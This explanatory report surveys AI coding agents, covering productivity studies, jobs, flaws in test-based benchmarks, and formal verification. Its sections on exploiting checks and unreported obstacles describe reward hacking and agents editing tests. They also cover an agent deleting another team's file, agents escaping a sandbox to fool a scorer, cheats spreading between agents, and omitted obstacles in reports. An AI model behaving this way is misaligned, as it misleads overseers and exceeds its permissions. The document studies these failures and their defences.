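METR ran a larger trial with the tools of late 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the real speedup was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI presumably helped most on those tasks, so leaving them out would make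 it look less useful. METR decided to redesign the study.

Suppose a developer has one task that takes ten hours by hand and two with AI, and another that takes three hours either way. If she submits only the second task, the trial will show no benefit, even though AI cuts her total time for both tasks from 13 hours to 5. As agents improve, more programmers will refuse to work without them, so this kind of experiment will get harder to run as the effect grows.

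Speed also matters only if the result is usable. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified count a task as solved when the changed software passes the tests, but the people who maintain a project apply further standards before they accept a change. In March 2026, METR reported that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects had reviewed nearly 300 changes written by agents and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fully solve the problem or broke other code, and others were too badly written.

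The maintainers didn't know which changes came from agents, and they rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. METR's estimate of one half allows for this inconsistency. The agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to respond to criticism, a chance that human contributors normally get. The study shows that a benchmark score of 60% might have corresponded to about 30% of changes that maintainers would accept as they stood, but it doesn't show that half of the work was worthless.

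### Jobs

If agents save programmers' time, employers may need fewer programmers, or they may order more software. Suppose each programmer can produce twice as much. Employers then need 25% fewer programmers if demand for software grows by half, but 50% more if it triples. Engineer's Codex expects a lot of new demand, because most companies have a long list of small bugs, improvements and experiments that were never worth a week of an engineer's time. The two rewrites are examples of such extra work.

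The best-known evidence of job losses concerns young programmers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. By July 2025, the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers had held up. This fits the idea that AI replaces the simple, well-specified tasks that companies used to give to beginners.

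But the decline began when coding models could do very little. Interest rates had just risen sharply, technology companies were reversing the hiring they had done during the pandemic, and a change in American tax law had made software development more expensive. The researchers found a similar pattern after accounting for shocks that affected whole companies. This rules out some of these explanations, but not the possibility that companies cut beginners first in any downturn.

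Official American statistics distinguish "computer programmers", who mainly write code to someone else's design, from "software developers", who also decide what to build. According to a *Washington Post* analysis from March 2025, the number of programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of developers had hardly changed. If AI caused this, it took over translating designs into code and left deciding what to build to people, much as compilers did. But part of the difference may only reflect a change in job titles. All these figures also predate the agents that carried out the two rewrites, so they are weak evidence about what is happening to programmers' jobs now.

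### How far the automation will go

The leading AI companies expect agents to take over a growing share of AI research, including work other than programming. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long a person would need to do them, and some of the ratings behind it come from Claude itself.

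There is also some outside evidence that this work is speeding up AI development. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this judgement.

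The writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and agents were not good enough then to have caused that. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was about the same size, so it may have come from the same change in training, made later. If so, coding agents would explain much less of the speedup.

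Another forum writer, Grendel1209 (2026), argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if agents had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should see a similar gain, since its models are not far behind. OpenAI's charts instead show code per contributor rising steeply while experiments per researcher have almost levelled off. This is good evidence that more code doesn't translate directly into more research. Agents could still help research, though, because experiments also need computing power, which agents can't supply by writing code, and helping researchers choose better experiments would not increase the count.

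In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep growing quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable result and on open-ended ones, and they expect that how quickly people and organisations adapt will determine how soon AI changes society. Much of the evidence on programming fits this account. Agents did best when they had a working program to copy, and worse when they had to satisfy a project's maintainers. The gap also helps explain why time horizons measured on well-specified tasks exceed what agents manage in ongoing projects.

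OpenAI's figures by type of work don't fit as well. The code that serves models to users is fairly easy to check, since engineers can compare its outputs with those of a slower version and time both, but agents succeeded at this work only 25% of the time. They succeeded 79% of the time at watching a training run for problems, which takes more judgement. A checkable result lets an agent keep trying and lets its developers train it on similar tasks, but the task can still be too hard.

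AI is also starting to do some of the open-ended work. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the report credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about how to train its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. One of them had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

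## Testing generated code, and how it passes while wrong

Most success rates for coding models count a program as right if it passes its tests, and reinforcement learning usually rewards passing them too. A typical test pairs an input with its expected output, so a test suite is a finite set of examples. A program can fit all of them and still be wrong, just as a wrong list program can fit DeepCoder's five examples.

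Suppose a function has to decide whether a year is a leap year, and it comes with three tests:

| Year | Right answer |
|---|---|
| 2024 | yes |
| 2023 | no |
| 2000 | yes |

A program that answers "yes" whenever the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests. But a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so the program is wrong about 1900. The test for 2000 doesn't expose the error because 2000 is a century year that is divisible by 400.

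Programmers often judge a test suite by its *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. This program has only one line, so any test gives 100% coverage, even though the exception is missing. Random testing could easily miss the mistake too, because the program is wrong for only 3 years in every 400. A test of 100 random years would miss it 47% of the time. However, the simple rule works for every year from 1901 to 2099, so the mistake wouldn't affect users of a holiday-booking site.

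The risk is greater when a system generates programs until one passes. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 100 times and writes 2 correct programs, 6 wrong ones that pass, and 92 that fail. A system that returns one of the passing programs at random will be wrong three times out of four. More attempts raise the chance of finding a program that passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

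Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, reviewed 33 studies of systems that fix bugs and use tests to decide which fixes to accept. For two early systems, SPR and Prophet, wrong fixes that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A later experiment had language models fix 449 bugs using generated tests, and then ran hidden tests that the models had not seen:

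| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First attempts that passed the generated tests | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed the generated tests after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

For each model, revising the code produced 22 more fixes that passed the generated tests. But the number of fixes that passed those tests and failed the hidden ones rose by 14 for one model and 13 for the other, so more than half of the apparent progress was false. Both models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. One study that Wu and colleagues reviewed found that novice programmers also wrote fixes that passed the tests they could see but failed others.

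### Weak tests

HumanEval, the 164 problems that OpenAI wrote for Codex, was an early example of a benchmark with weak tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced HumanEval+, which has about 80 times as many tests. A language model wrote some of the new inputs, and a program made others by altering existing ones. A reference solution supplied the correct outputs. The new tests exposed a lot of wrong code that had passed the old ones, which lowered the models' scores.

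SWE-bench Verified has a similar weakness. Its 500 tasks come from real Python projects, and most of its tests are ones the developers wrote to check their own fixes. Such tests can work well for the developers and still miss mistakes that someone else might make.

In one task, an agent has to change how Django, a toolkit for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the developers' code converts it first, in case someone entered a number. The test tries only the password "secret", which is already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 fixes from leading agents that passed without the conversion.

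Yu and colleagues strengthened the benchmark's tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for the code around each fix, including lines that the existing tests never ran. Then it wrote *mutants*, plausible but wrong versions of the developers' fix. Whenever a mutant passed all the tests, the model wrote a new test to reject it. The one-line program in the leap-year example could be such a mutant, and a test for 1900 would reject it.

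Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 fixes from the top 30 agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. They examined 100 of the rejected fixes by hand and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete, meaning they handled the main case but missed others.

The 19.8% may be somewhat too high. The new tests were modeled on the developers' fix, and in 53 of the 500 tasks they required details of that fix that a correct program didn't need. Yu and colleagues found these tests by hand and corrected or removed them. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 fixes, or about 15%.

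Even a careful reader often can't tell whether a fix is wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier audit, PatchDiff, which compared 877 passing fixes with the developers' own. Of the 877, 68 failed tests that the projects already had but the benchmark didn't run. On newly generated inputs, 260 behaved differently from the developers' fixes. The auditors examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They were uncertain about the other 51 because the task didn't specify what the program should do.

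Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues' method lowered scores by an average of 14.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger tasks in several programming languages.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct program that calls the function anything else fails.

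The audit covered tasks that o3 found difficult, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But strict tests like these also favour models whose training data included the answer. The tests for one Django task require a setting called `edit_only`, which isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2 included the setting after writing in its reasoning that Django might have added it around version 4.1. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory.

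OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and engineers flagged 34.1% in a separate review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the task description specifies one space and the hidden test requires two.

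Yet the best score on this benchmark had reached 80.3%. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the top model must have passed at least 7.7% of all tasks despite their being broken. Weak tests can explain some of this, but the agents' review put only 4.1% of tasks in that category. On the rest, the model presumably guessed or remembered what the tests wanted. (The engineers gave weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, but they also found more broken tasks, so a gap remains.)

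Weak tests raise coding models' scores and overly strict tests lower them, so these audits don't show whether the models are better or worse than their scores suggest. The size of each effect differs between benchmarks, and a difference of a few points between two models may come entirely from faulty tests.

### Exploiting the check

A program can also pass because it targets the tests. This one passes all three leap-year tests: "If the year is 2000 or 2024, answer yes. Otherwise, answer no." It contains no rule for leap years. An agent that can edit files can also change or delete the tests, or alter the software that reports the results. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the check without doing the task.

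The one-line program that divides by 4 looks like an ordinary mistake, and only a new input exposes it. An exploit often leaves visible traces, such as the exact test inputs in the program or a change to a test file. The log of the agent's actions may also show that the agent searched for the tests or the answers.

Training on test results can reward this behaviour because a reward for passing doesn't depend on how the program passed. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a hard problem. Seven are real attempts that fail, and the eighth returns the expected answers for the known test inputs. Under the formula Nous Research used in training, the eighth program gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Training would then make the model more likely to special-case the tests and less likely to attempt the problem. The danger is greatest on problems the model can't yet solve,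 because it writes no correct programs that could also earn the reward.

Models differ enormously in how often they exploit checks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of 20 models, in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each model attempting every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using.

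The rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. There were few scenarios, so the individual rates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Sampling error of that size couldn't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The scenarios cover much more than unit tests, so the rates don't estimate how often an agent will special-case a test in someone's project.

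Impossible tasks make exploits easier to recognise. If someone changes the leap-year tests to require "no" for 2024, which is a leap year, a program that follows the description must fail, so any program that passes was written to satisfy the tests rather than the description. OpenAI built a related evaluation after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test to attack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

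The new evaluation gives a model difficult or impossible tasks and records whether it uses systems it isn't permitted to use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI normally adds, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This suggests developers can greatly reduce at least the kinds of exploit they test for.

Exploits can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected.

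The instruction may have contributed to the first 33%, since an agent could reasonably take it to mean that the tests were the whole specification. It doesn't explain why seeing one cheat had such a large effect. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with no shared work to copy, at a rate of 70% compared with 32% for agents that had seen none. This is a good reason for projects like the Bun rewrite, where dozens of agents work together, to remove rejected exploits from the shared files instead of just labelling them.

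### Security flaws

Some failures involve behaviour that the tests don't check. Suppose a website lets staff look up customers by surname, and the program puts whatever they type between single quotation marks in a database command. It works for Smith and Jones. But if someone types a quotation mark followed by the right database code, the database treats the code as part of the command and may return every customer's record. This flaw is called *SQL injection*. Testing 500 names like Smith would not reveal it, but testing O'Brien might, because the apostrophe ends the text early and causes an error.

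Passing additional ordinary tests is weak evidence that code is secure, because attackers look for the rare input that causes harm, while tests usually contain inputs the programmer expects. The person requesting the program may also not mention security, particularly if they have no training in programming.

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having models write the server side of web applications and then attacking the programs. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that had passed all the functional tests. An earlier study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), found security flaws in about 40% of 1,689 programs that GitHub's Copilot wrote for situations that often lead to known weaknesses.

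Neither figure shows whether people would have done better. *Lost at C?* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) had 58 students write a program in C, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. So the assistant made little difference in that setting, although students are not a demanding standard. All three studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they are better evidence that functional tests miss security flaws than of how many of them today's models produce.

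### Obstacles that the agent doesn't report

An agent's final message can also mislead by what it leaves out. Suppose a user asks an agent to write a program that imports customer records and to test it on a particular file. The file is missing, so the agent makes up a few records, tests the program on those, and reports only that it works. The code may be correct, but the user now believes it can handle the real records, when nobody has tested it on them.

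OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so a model that rarely exploits checks can still give an incomplete account of its work.

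Further tests of the program won't reveal such an omission. Someone has to compare the agent's report with the record of what it did, or the system has to show missing files and skipped tests automatically. Even ordinary test software can misreport results. Wu and colleagues describe an audit that corrected how SWE-bench's software reads test results. The correction changed the outcomes for 79 fixes on SWE-bench Verified, although the tests and programs stayed the same.

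### Better tests and instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent more clearly what counts as doing the job. OpenAI reports that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduces omissions by its new models. In the Bun rewrite, agents stopped replacing difficult functions with empty ones within hours after Sumner gave the reviewing agents new instructions. But both problems were already known, and an instruction is less likely to help against an exploit that nobody has thought of.

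Hidden tests help because a program can't special-case inputs that the model has never seen. In the experiment with 449 bugs, hidden tests rejected between 22% and 36% of the fixes that had passed the generated tests. But if an agent can resubmit its program until the hidden tests pass, it is fitting the program to those tests too, even if the only feedback is "pass" or "fail".

Hidden tests are less useful for identifying exploits. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where it was easy to hard-code answers or edit the test files, then compared several ways of detecting such cheating against human review. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. This is probably because a program can fail a hidden test through an ordinary mistake, so failure doesn't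 show that the agent cheated.

Tests are also more informative if their author works from the requirements rather than the code. Someone who writes tests by running the one-line leap-year program and recording its answers will record the wrong answer, "yes", for 1900. Wu and colleagues describe a repair system, UnsatGuided, that had this problem. It added tests generated from the faulty program, which reduced new damage to working features in 16 of 19 relevant cases. But for fixes that only partly removed the original bug, the added tests helped in two cases and did harm in two, because some of them passed only if the program kept the behaviour that needed to change.

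Language models can write tests from a description, but good tests are hard to write. SWEPatchTest, another benchmark in the review, has 619 tasks and more than 82,000 attempted fixes. In its best reported setup, the generated tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix in 59% of tasks. They accepted every sampled fix labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong in only 9% of tasks. The second standard is very strict, because one misjudged fix fails the task. The labels are also imperfect, because they come from the original benchmarks' imperfect tests. Still, a test that detects the original bug often can't distinguish good fixes from bad ones.

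In *property-based testing*, the programmer states a rule that should always hold, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs, so no one has to work out the right output for each input. For example, a sorting program's output must be in order and contain the same items as its input. Similarly, any 400 consecutive years must include exactly 97 leap years. The one-line program gives 100, so this test catches the error whatever the starting year, while testing a single random year would catch it less than 1% of the time.

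Some properties, such as not crashing and not misusing memory, apply to almost any program. Opad, a tool that checks for these, rejected 321 of 427 wrong fixes in a study that Wu and colleagues cite. But when researchers built Opad into the repair system SPR, SPR correctly fixed only one more bug. Rejecting a wrong program helps only if the system can then find a correct one. Larger test suites also take longer to run, and in another study in the review, they reduced the number of correct fixes because the system had less time left to search.

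A property-based test still tries only a sample of inputs. The leap-year function is an exception because its answers repeat every 400 years, so a computer can check a whole cycle in an instant. Most functions have too many possible inputs to check this way, so only a proof can cover them all.

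## Proving generated code correct

*Formal verification* means giving a machine-checked proof that a program satisfies a logical specification on every permitted input. A proof can cover all of these inputs because it involves reasoning about the program instead of running it. In the 1970s, deductive synthesis systems extracted the program from the proof. Today a coding model can write the program by any method, as long as it also supplies a proof that the program meets its specification.

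The specification usually has two parts. A *precondition* describes the permitted inputs, and a *postcondition* describes how the output must relate to the input. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing the element at position k from a list, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is less than the length of the list. The postcondition is that the output is one element shorter, everything before position k is unchanged, and everything after it has moved one place to the left.

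A real bug shows how a short proof can cover endlessly many inputs. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, sometimes cut off part of a chart because it calculated the edges from a simplified set of points. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, specify the correct result as the smallest rectangle that contains every point. Their program starts with a rectangle around the first point and goes through the others, moving a side outwards whenever a point lies beyond it. A proof can go like this:

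1. After the first point, the rectangle is the smallest one around the points so far.
2. If that is true before the program looks at a new point, it is still true afterwards, because the program moves a side only if it has to, and only as far as the new point.
3. So it is true after the last point, however many there are.

The statement that stays true throughout is called a *loop invariant*. The same argument works for three points and for three million.

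### Why nobody has to trust the model

In verified code generation, the model writes a program and a proof, and a checker accepts or rejects them. After a rejection, the model gets the error messages and tries again. Dafny, a language designed for verification, and Verus, a tool for Rust, pass most of the proof to an automatic solver, so the model only has to add hints such as loop invariants. In Lean and Rocq, the model writes the proof in explicit steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each one. Ye and colleagues note that solvers are black boxes, which makes a failed proof hard to debug, while explicit steps show the model where it went wrong.

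Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is routine. If the model writes an invalid proof, whether by mistake or to deceive the user, the checker will reject it at the first step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The user therefore has to trust the checker, the specification and any stated assumptions, but not the model.

A proof shows that generated code meets its specification only if the model can't skip part of the proof or change the specification. Lean has a command, `sorry`, that leaves a gap in a proof, and Dafny accepts `assume(false)`, which makes anything provable. A model could also replace the postcondition with "true", which every program satisfies. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues had to block all of these tricks in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025).

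The checker can also be wrong. In August 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published a report on a bug in its kernel that affected soundness, the guarantee that it accepts only valid proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions the bug and concludes that a Lean proof is still important evidence, but that AI-written ones need some further tests first. One safeguard is to run a second checker, and Lean can export its proofs for this purpose, as de Moura points out in *Lean* (2026). A false proof would then be accepted only if both checkers had a bug that let it through.

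### Specifying a sort

Sorting a list of numbers seems easy to specify, because the output y should be in ascending order:

for all positions i < j in y:  y[i] ≤ y[j]

But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A checker would accept that program, and it would be right to. The output must also be a rearrangement of the input x, which means that every value v occurs equally often in both:

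for all values v:  count(v, y) = count(v, x)

Weaker versions of the second condition don't work. The table shows four possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 2, 1].

| Output | In order | Same length as input | Same set of values | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no | no | no |
| [1, 1, 1, 1] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 2, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 2, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

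Together, the two formulas allow only one output for each list of numbers, so a program proven to satisfy them can't return a wrong one. But they don't limit how long the program takes. A program that tries every rearrangement until it finds one in order also satisfies them, even though a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. For a list of customers sorted by surname, the formulas would also need an extra condition to keep two customers called Smith in their original order.

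Larger projects can have the same problem. In early 2026, AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original (Lorica, 2026, *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*). Users need this property, but a "compressor" that leaves the data unchanged also has it. A full specification must also require the output to follow the zlib format, or at least to be smaller for typical files.

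Small logical errors in a specification can be just as serious. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, if the list isn't empty. The specification should be "if the list is not empty, then the result is its largest number". If someone writes "the list is not empty *and* the result is its largest number", no program can satisfy it, because it's false for the empty list whatever the program returns.

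### Models prove more easily than they specify

That slip occurs in 15 of the reference specifications in *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 161 small Lean problems designed to test the whole process. The model reads a description, writes a specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden reference specification written by a person. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. In the original tests, the best systems completed every step for one problem.

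A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three coding agents on the benchmark. The best agent completed 59 problems by the original standard, and most of the remaining failures came from flaws in the benchmark. The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. When allowed to use its own specifications, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a reasonable specification and a program that provably satisfied it for 151 of the 157 feasible problems (96.2%). The agents judged which specifications were reasonable, although the researchers inspected Claude's results.

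Verification specialists got about half of these specifications wrong, and the proofs often failed to reveal the errors. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications. A specification that is too strict can make a proof fail, but one that is too weak only makes the proof easier.

Other early results also show how fast proof writing improved. In VERINA's tests in 2025, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of 189 problems and good specifications for 52.3%, but a successful proof for only 4.9%. Bursuc and colleagues gave models the specification and asked for the program and proof, which they call *vericoding*. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which they used 6,861 after quality checks in the main tests:

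| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

Dafny was easiest partly because its whole numbers can be any size, whereas Verus requires proof that no calculation exceeds the range of the machine's numbers. The low score for Lean is out of date, given agents' results on CLEVER a few months later. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

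Two benchmarks from September 2026 test models on more practical code. For *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 problems in four common languages. The model must write its own specification and then a program that satisfies it. A separate automatic check determines whether the specification covers every requirement on a hidden list. The table shows their best results, which came from Claude Sonnet 5 using a procedure that first lists the requirements one by one and later uses the checker's errors to repair the code.

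| Language | Program satisfies the model's specification | Specification also covers every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| C | 77% | 31% |
| Java | 97% | 73% |
| Rust | 97% | 73% |
| Python | 90% | 85% |

Fewer than half of the "verified" C programs had a complete specification. A C specification must also cover easily forgotten details, such as which parts of memory the program may change.

Ma and colleagues built specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help.

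| What the agent received | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 85.0% |
| A proof checker, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A proof checker and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three different checkers. Writing its own specification didn't help the agent, probably because any misunderstanding carries over into the specification, as it does into tests the agent writes itself. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other language models. Most of those that failed were right about the functions they covered but left out changes the task required elsewhere.

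The gain from a correct specification is probably inflated. The agents that wrote the specifications had seen the official fix and the hidden tests, and had adjusted the specifications until a program that satisfied them would pass. Some of SWE-bench's tests require details missing from the task description, and a specification written this way can supply them. The gain therefore reflects knowledge of exactly what the tests require as well as the value of formal logic.

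*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote acceptable specifications for only 28% of the HumanEval problems. To count as acceptable, a specification had to come with proofs that it allowed hundreds of known correct outputs. Gemini could write those proofs for only 30% of the specifications written by human experts, so the 28% mostly measures how hard the proofs were.

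### An operating system and 123 libraries

The best-documented large example is xv6, a small operating system that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses for teaching. Its kernel, the central part that manages memory, files and running programs, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified the kernel in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. Verifying it is much harder than its size suggests, because several processor cores run the code at once and an interrupt or power failure can occur at almost any moment.

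The work took 102 days, including the time Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed to develop their method of proof. Claude Code wrote most of the proof, which has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for every line of xv6. Nobody had to read the proof, since Rocq checked it. But the researchers had to plan it in detail and help design its intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

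For comparison, *ai could make formal verification economically viable* (2025) reports that the proof of seL4, a well-known kernel verified before language models, took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C. If both xv6 researchers had worked full time throughout, their project would have taken about seven person-months. The two proofs cover different properties, and the xv6 team could build on years of research since seL4, so AI doesn't account for the whole difference.

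The proof effort exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. The final theorem covers the kernel and several small programs that run on it. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Like the first sorting formula, the theorem also allows a system that produces no output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note this, and add that running xv6 is enough to see that it does respond.

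A larger project proved less about each program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in work with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs unusual inputs and watches for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the researchers automatically converted the OSS-Fuzz tests into specifications. Each proof shows that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure, whereas a test only tries many random inputs. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and the project found hundreds of bugs that random testing had missed.

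### Is proof the answer to untrusted code?

Models can write code much faster than people can read it. Tests check only some inputs, and an agent may learn to exploit them. A reviewer can miss a subtle mistake, particularly one designed to be missed. With a proof, the reviewer can read the specification instead of the program, and the specification is usually shorter. In VERINA, the median program has nine lines and the median specification has four. The proof gives the same guarantee whether the program came from a careful engineer, a careless model or a model trying to insert a flaw, but it rules out only flaws that violate the specification.

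Proofs used to take too much work for nearly all software, but models have removed much of that work. Proof may even speed up development. Lorica describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed every test. If a proof had to show that stored data can always be read back, the agent could try any change, and the checker would reject that one. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues on these grounds that development at AI speed is usable only with machine checking. Its author designed a computer chip in weeks of evenings and weekends by directing a group of agents and checking their work with proofs.

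Someone still has to put the user's intent into the specification. A proof can't determine what a "like" button should do when a visitor clicks it twice. If a model writes the specification, the user has to check that it matches what they meant, and most people find logical formulas harder to read than code. The benchmark results suggest that getting the specification right is now the main difficulty, at least outside small, well-described functions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) agree in *The proof is in the spec*, but they work for a company that sells verification services.

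Proponents can reply that tests and reviews also depend on understanding the user's intent, and that a specification can itself be tested. Ma and colleagues made small changes to each correct program and required the checker to reject most of the altered versions. They also confirmed that the original, faulty code failed. Such checks would reveal that the first sorting formula allows an empty list, but they are less likely to reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

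A proof also doesn't guarantee anything about parts of the system that it leaves out or describes wrongly. Matplotlib stores coordinates as floating-point numbers, which include a special "not a number" value, but the proof about its rectangles uses exact fractions and doesn't cover that value. The proof also applies to a program in the checker's language, not to the Python code that users run. Ma and colleagues compared the two on at least 100,000 inputs per task, so the guarantee for the Python code still depends on testing.

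Researchers can reduce this gap by proving more of the system. The xv6 proof covers the bytes that the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate it. But it relies on a detailed description of the processor, and the researchers found a bug in that description. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that a program will finish, or that one program can't observe another's secrets. Attackers can sometimes work out a password from how long a program takes to check it, so a program can satisfy its specification and still leak information. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but warns that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified". The label is informative only if it comes with the exact theorem and its assumptions.

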